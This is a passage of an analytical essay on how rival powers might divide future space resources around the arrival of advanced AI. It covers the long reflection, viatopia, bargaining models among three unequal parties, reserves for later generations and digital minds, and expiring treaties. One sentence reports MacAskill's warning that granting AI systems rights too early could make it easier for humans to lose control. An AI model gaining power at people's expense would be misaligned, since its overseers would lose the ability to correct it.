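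Peace between owners is not enough to produce this cooperation. A treaty that protected every share absolutely would stop owners from robbing one another, but it would also rule out the tax. Owners could agree to a tax later, but if that required everyone's consent, each would have a reason to demand an exemption. The original division would therefore have to include a limited power to tax.

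## Is it wise and fair to divide early?

If a division has to include a tax, rights for residents and limits on what owners may do, somebody has to decide all of these at the start. Cautious rivals find it easiest to agree on shares while nobody knows who would win a race. But they also know least then about what distant resources are good for, who else might deserve a share, and what they would value after more thought. If they wait until they understand these things better, one of them may already have won the race.

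Forethought's study of early deals distinguishes bad luck from bad judgement. Someone who insures a house that never burns down loses the premium but has made no mistake. But someone who sells her claim to a galaxy because she can't imagine wanting more than she has may later realise that she reasoned badly. For much the same reason, the law stops children from taking on debt. Adults who make a bad bargain can usually earn the money back, but if machines did all the work, a person who had signed away her share might never recover it.

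### The case for waiting

In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *What is existential security?*, Toby Ord recommends that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what is worth doing, and only then do it. Ord and MacAskill call the second phase the long reflection. Ord suggests centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million years.

If civilisation could last a billion years, waiting 10,000 years to decide who owns the galaxies would use up 0.001 percent of that time, whereas a hasty mistake might last for all of it. In a comment on a forum post, *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord puts the upper limit on waiting at millions of years, after which humanity would start to lose an appreciable part of its future. He is hopeful because people have made so much moral progress in the last three thousand years, even though very few of them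 were free to think about such questions.

More time may not be enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and care a great deal about status. Dai thinks humanity should fix these faults before it builds extremely powerful technology, but isn't sure it can. The people negotiating an early division would have the same faults, and those who care most about status might fight hardest for the larger share.

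MacAskill now prefers viatopia, a broader idea than the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a stage from which society is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. A society that doesn't know what that future looks like can still seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill distrusts detailed utopias because past ones often look horrifying today. But he also thinks that solving problems one at a time gives too little guidance when, for example, people must choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to make it safer.

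A division could be part of a viatopia if it prevented war and left people free to change their minds, but not if it were a treaty that permanently assigned every galaxy to an owner and a purpose.

### Could waiting become coercive?

Goldstein and Salib call both ideas "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning they sound liberal in the abstract but may become illiberal in practice. An economy growing at 3 percent a year becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years. A society that wanted to finish reflecting before it changed that much would have to prevent even ordinary growth, and perhaps ban AI development and space settlement. Goldstein and Salib also argue that liberal societies already reflect on their values all the time, and ask what a long reflection would add.

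An AI might do millions of years of thinking in an hour. But if its conclusions seemed strange, governments would have to either impose them on people or let the AI argue for them like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib prefer to let it argue, though they suspect it would persuade few people.

Robin Hanson, who worries about cultural drift, thinks a long reflection might never end. In excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he points out that many small local changes can add up within decades to a change that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take something like a world government. People would get used to a world that hardly changed, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going.

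Ord replies that he and MacAskill proposed delaying only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, so medicine and ordinary business could continue. This answers much of the objection about growth. But preventing every government and company from taking those steps for centuries would still require an enforcer about as strong as the one a division needs.

Goldstein and Salib object to viatopia's formal definition, which requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best future. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could seize power and would then have a 20 percent chance of creating a society worth exactly 50 percent of that best future, while a liberal society would be certain to reach 45 percent. The coup is worth only 10 percent on average, but only the coup could lead to viatopia.

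This is a good reason not to treat the threshold as the only thing that matters, but MacAskill wants to prevent autocracy and doesn't recommend pursuing the threshold whatever the odds. The example is more useful as a warning about people who might seize power and claim they were only steering humanity towards a better future.

### Waiting while rivals race

A long reflection is supposed to begin once humanity is safe. But *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues that becoming safe would probably require large, irreversible decisions about global government, AI and space, the same decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. The forum entry *Long reflection* credits this objection to Felix Stocker and Hanson.

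A country that paused alone could also lose everything to one that didn't. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill describes this as a prisoner's dilemma but sees some hope for an agreement to slow down. An economy that doubled every six months would be about a thousand times as large after five years, and most leaders would probably not want to risk their positions in such an upheaval. Spies would make it hard to speed up in secret for long, so each country could respond if the other broke its word. MacAskill also considers letting one country build a long lead and then slow down, but warns that this could leave a single power in control.

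Rivals who want to wait therefore need an agreement too, and they have to weigh how likely it is to hold against how likely a division is to hold. Suppose a world that keeps all its options is worth 100, a secure division 60 and victory by one side 20. If a failed pause leads to victory by one side, waiting is better than dividing only if the pause has more than a 50 percent chance of lasting. Someone who thought a division would sacrifice very little might want better odds before choosing to wait.

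Dividing early should at least leave more options open than one side's victory would. Suppose each of two powers has an independent 30 percent chance of adopting much better values after a century of thought. If one conquers the other, the chance that the remaining power adopts such values is 30 percent. If both survive, the chance that at least one does is 51 percent, and it might then persuade the other. Two surviving powers could also agree to merge later, but a defeated power couldn't recover its share just by deciding to.

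The parties could agree now on what share each would get if anyone ever claimed the resources of space, and agree to claim nothing for the time being. Each would then have less to fear from waiting, and they could decide later how to use the resources.

### Three unequal parties

Suppose A, B and C want to divide 10,000 units. A is the strongest but has the fewest people, while C is the weakest and has the most. If they race, the winner gets everything and each loser is left with one unit.

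| | A | B | C | Value to someone who could be anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 million | 3 million | 6 million | |
| Chance of winning a race | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Shares by present power | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 410 |
| Equal shares for each party | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 820 |
| Equal shares for each person | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

If shares follow present power, a person in A gets 36 times as much as a person in C. But if value rises with the logarithm of resources, a race is worth only about 250 guaranteed units to A, 16 to B and 3 to C, so all three would prefer equal shares for each person to a race. This is true even if A is only asking for what it could expect to win. A can demand 6,000 because the others have more to fear from a breakdown, but it would still gain from a deal that gave it 1,000.

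If all three instead value every unit equally, dividing according to their present power is about the only split they would all accept, unless the race would destroy a lot.

The last column of the table shows what each division is worth to a person who doesn't know which party she will belong to. She has a 10 percent chance of being in A, 30 percent of being in B and 60 percent of being in C. Each figure is the guaranteed amount, per million people, that she would value as highly as this gamble. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people choosing this way would want the highest average welfare. Rawls thought they would try to make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Here, giving each person an equal share does best on both tests.

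Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments don't always favor equal shares. Suppose giving A 2,000 units would let it build better machines for everyone and raise the total to 12,000. The other nine million people would then have about 1,110 units per million instead of 1,000. Harsanyi and Rawls would both allow this inequality, but a strict rule of equal shares would forbid it.

Anyone who wants many value systems to survive might prefer equal shares for each party, because a religion with 10,000 members would get only 10 of the 10,000 units if each person got an equal share. But equal shares for each party would encourage A to split into ten parties and claim ten shares. Negotiators could instead divide the units by population and guarantee every established community a small minimum.

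Forethought suggests that an early deal may be fairer than a later one because it resembles a choice by people who don't know their position. This is true of two rivals with even odds. But A already knows that it is strong, and a country with no chance of winning knows that it has none. Uncertainty about who will win makes A more generous only towards parties that might beat it.

### Claimants who cannot bargain

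Most countries are not racing to build superintelligence, but some still have something to bargain with. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are essential to the supply chain for AI chips, and that new factories take a long time to build. He expects these countries to have considerable influence early in an intelligence explosion. They would lose much of it once others could make the chips themselves, so negotiating early might suit them better than negotiating late. Countries without such an industry would depend on others to speak for them.

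Later generations have no bargaining power. Under Drexler's Inheritance Day, they would get only what others chose to give them. Thomas Jefferson, by contrast, wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should therefore expire after 19 years. But redividing resources every 19 years would discourage long projects, as the jubilee rule would.

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital beings could reproduce faster than humans and live in more places. If some of them can suffer or have interests of their own, a division among today's humans would leave out nearly everyone it affects. But giving every AI an equal share would create a race to make copies, which is also a threat to Inheritance Day. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that if each AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide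 the election.

AI systems might not ask for a share even if they deserved one. MacAskill expects companies to train them not to demand rights, since the companies profit from owning them. He also warns that giving AI systems too many rights too early could make it easier for humans to lose control. The first treaty could protect AI systems from cruelty and leave open whether they should own part of space.

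Animals cannot negotiate, and a share of a galaxy would do little for a farmed animal. A ban on cruelty in every share would help it more. Wild animals are a harder case, because their trustee would have to side either with people who want to leave nature alone or with people who want to reduce the hunger and disease in it.

### Limits, cancellations and reserves

Forethought considers capping the share of future resources that people may commit in private deals, perhaps at 10 percent. Someone who made a terrible bargain would then still have the other 90 percent.

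Great powers could try something similar. Suppose two cautious rivals with even odds divide only 1,000 of the 10,000 units equally and race for the rest. The winner ends up with 9,500 and the loser with 500. Each would value this gamble as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units or so, compared with 100 for an unrestricted race and 5,000 for an even division of everything. Protecting a tenth of the resources would bring a large part of the benefit of dividing everything. But the race would still be dangerous. The winner would also have 19 times as much as the loser, who would need strong protection to keep anything.

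The parties could also agree on grounds for cancelling the deal. Courts release people from contracts they signed under duress or because of certain serious mistakes, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests broader grounds for deals about future resources, perhaps with an AI system chosen in advance to decide whether someone badly misjudged the terms. The judge would have to ignore how things turned out. If A accepted half at even odds and later learned that it would have won, it was unlucky and should be held to the deal. But A would have a fair complaint if B had hidden a breakthrough during the negotiations. A power that had grown much stronger would have a strong incentive to present its bad luck as a mistake, and it might not accept a ruling against it.

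Forethought also considers requiring people to show that they understand a deal before signing it. This could protect people from selling something valuable for almost nothing, as many Russians did with their vouchers. But whoever wrote the test could use it to exclude people they disliked, and the test wouldn't protect those who had no say in the deal.

A reserve would help them more. The parties could hold back, say, 2,000 of the 10,000 units for later generations, digital minds and countries that had no part in the talks. If the reserve consisted of distant galaxies, Ord's estimate suggests it could stay unused for a very long time with little loss. But someone would have to guard it, because neighbouring owners might treat it as unclaimed. The trustees would also need rules for releasing it. If they gave half of what was left to each new generation, the tenth would get about 2 units.

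### Why an expiry date may restart the race

Governments often sign agreements that expire. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports that in a random sample of 234 international agreements, just over half of the environmental ones and more than 80 percent of the economic ones had a fixed term. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) explains that states can learn from experience under a first agreement who gains from it, and then renegotiate.

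The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to keep the price of coffee up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large quotas, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that they could agree only because the quotas would expire. Governments revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

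Forethought suggests a similar approach for future resources. A first deal could cover only what the parties might use within about 20 years, and they could negotiate the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty may have been easier to sign because it allowed for a review after 30 years. Twenty years could be a very long time for AI systems that think much faster than people, so MacAskill suggests that a deal could also expire after a set amount of computation.

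The danger is that the parties will spend the term preparing for the next division. Suppose A and B divide 10,000 units equally for 20 years and expect military strength to determine the next division. In the simple model of arming, each would spend 2,500 units on weapons and still receive half. Brazil could survive a smaller coffee quota, but a power that fell behind militarily before the renegotiation might lose its independence.

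They may also disagree about how long the agreement should last. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up by accepting an agreement that is hard to leave. A rising power would therefore tend to want a short agreement, and a declining power a long one.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes a related problem in climate treaties. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a stricter limit in the next round. Countries that foresee this build fewer wind farms. If investment falls far enough, a series of short-term agreements can be worse than no agreement. Rivals dividing space would be more likely to build too many weapons, but like the countries that build too few wind farms, they would be trying to enter the next negotiation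 in a better position.

Harstad's remedy, described in a University of Oslo article, is a long agreement that the parties can renegotiate, like a trade agreement. The old terms continue until everyone accepts new ones. If A and B each kept 5,000 units whenever talks failed, A would gain nothing from extra weapons unless it was willing to break the treaty. But anyone who benefits from a bad rule can keep it by refusing to negotiate. For example, if the first treaty let owners mistreat digital minds, those owners could block any change.

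The parties could therefore make only part of the division permanent. Suppose A and B each keep 3,000 units permanently and renegotiate the other 4,000 every 20 years. In the arming model, they would together spend 2,000 units preparing for each renegotiation, compared with 5,000 if all 10,000 were renegotiated. At worst, one party would have 3,000 units and the other 7,000. The smaller party might still survive if defence were easier than attack.
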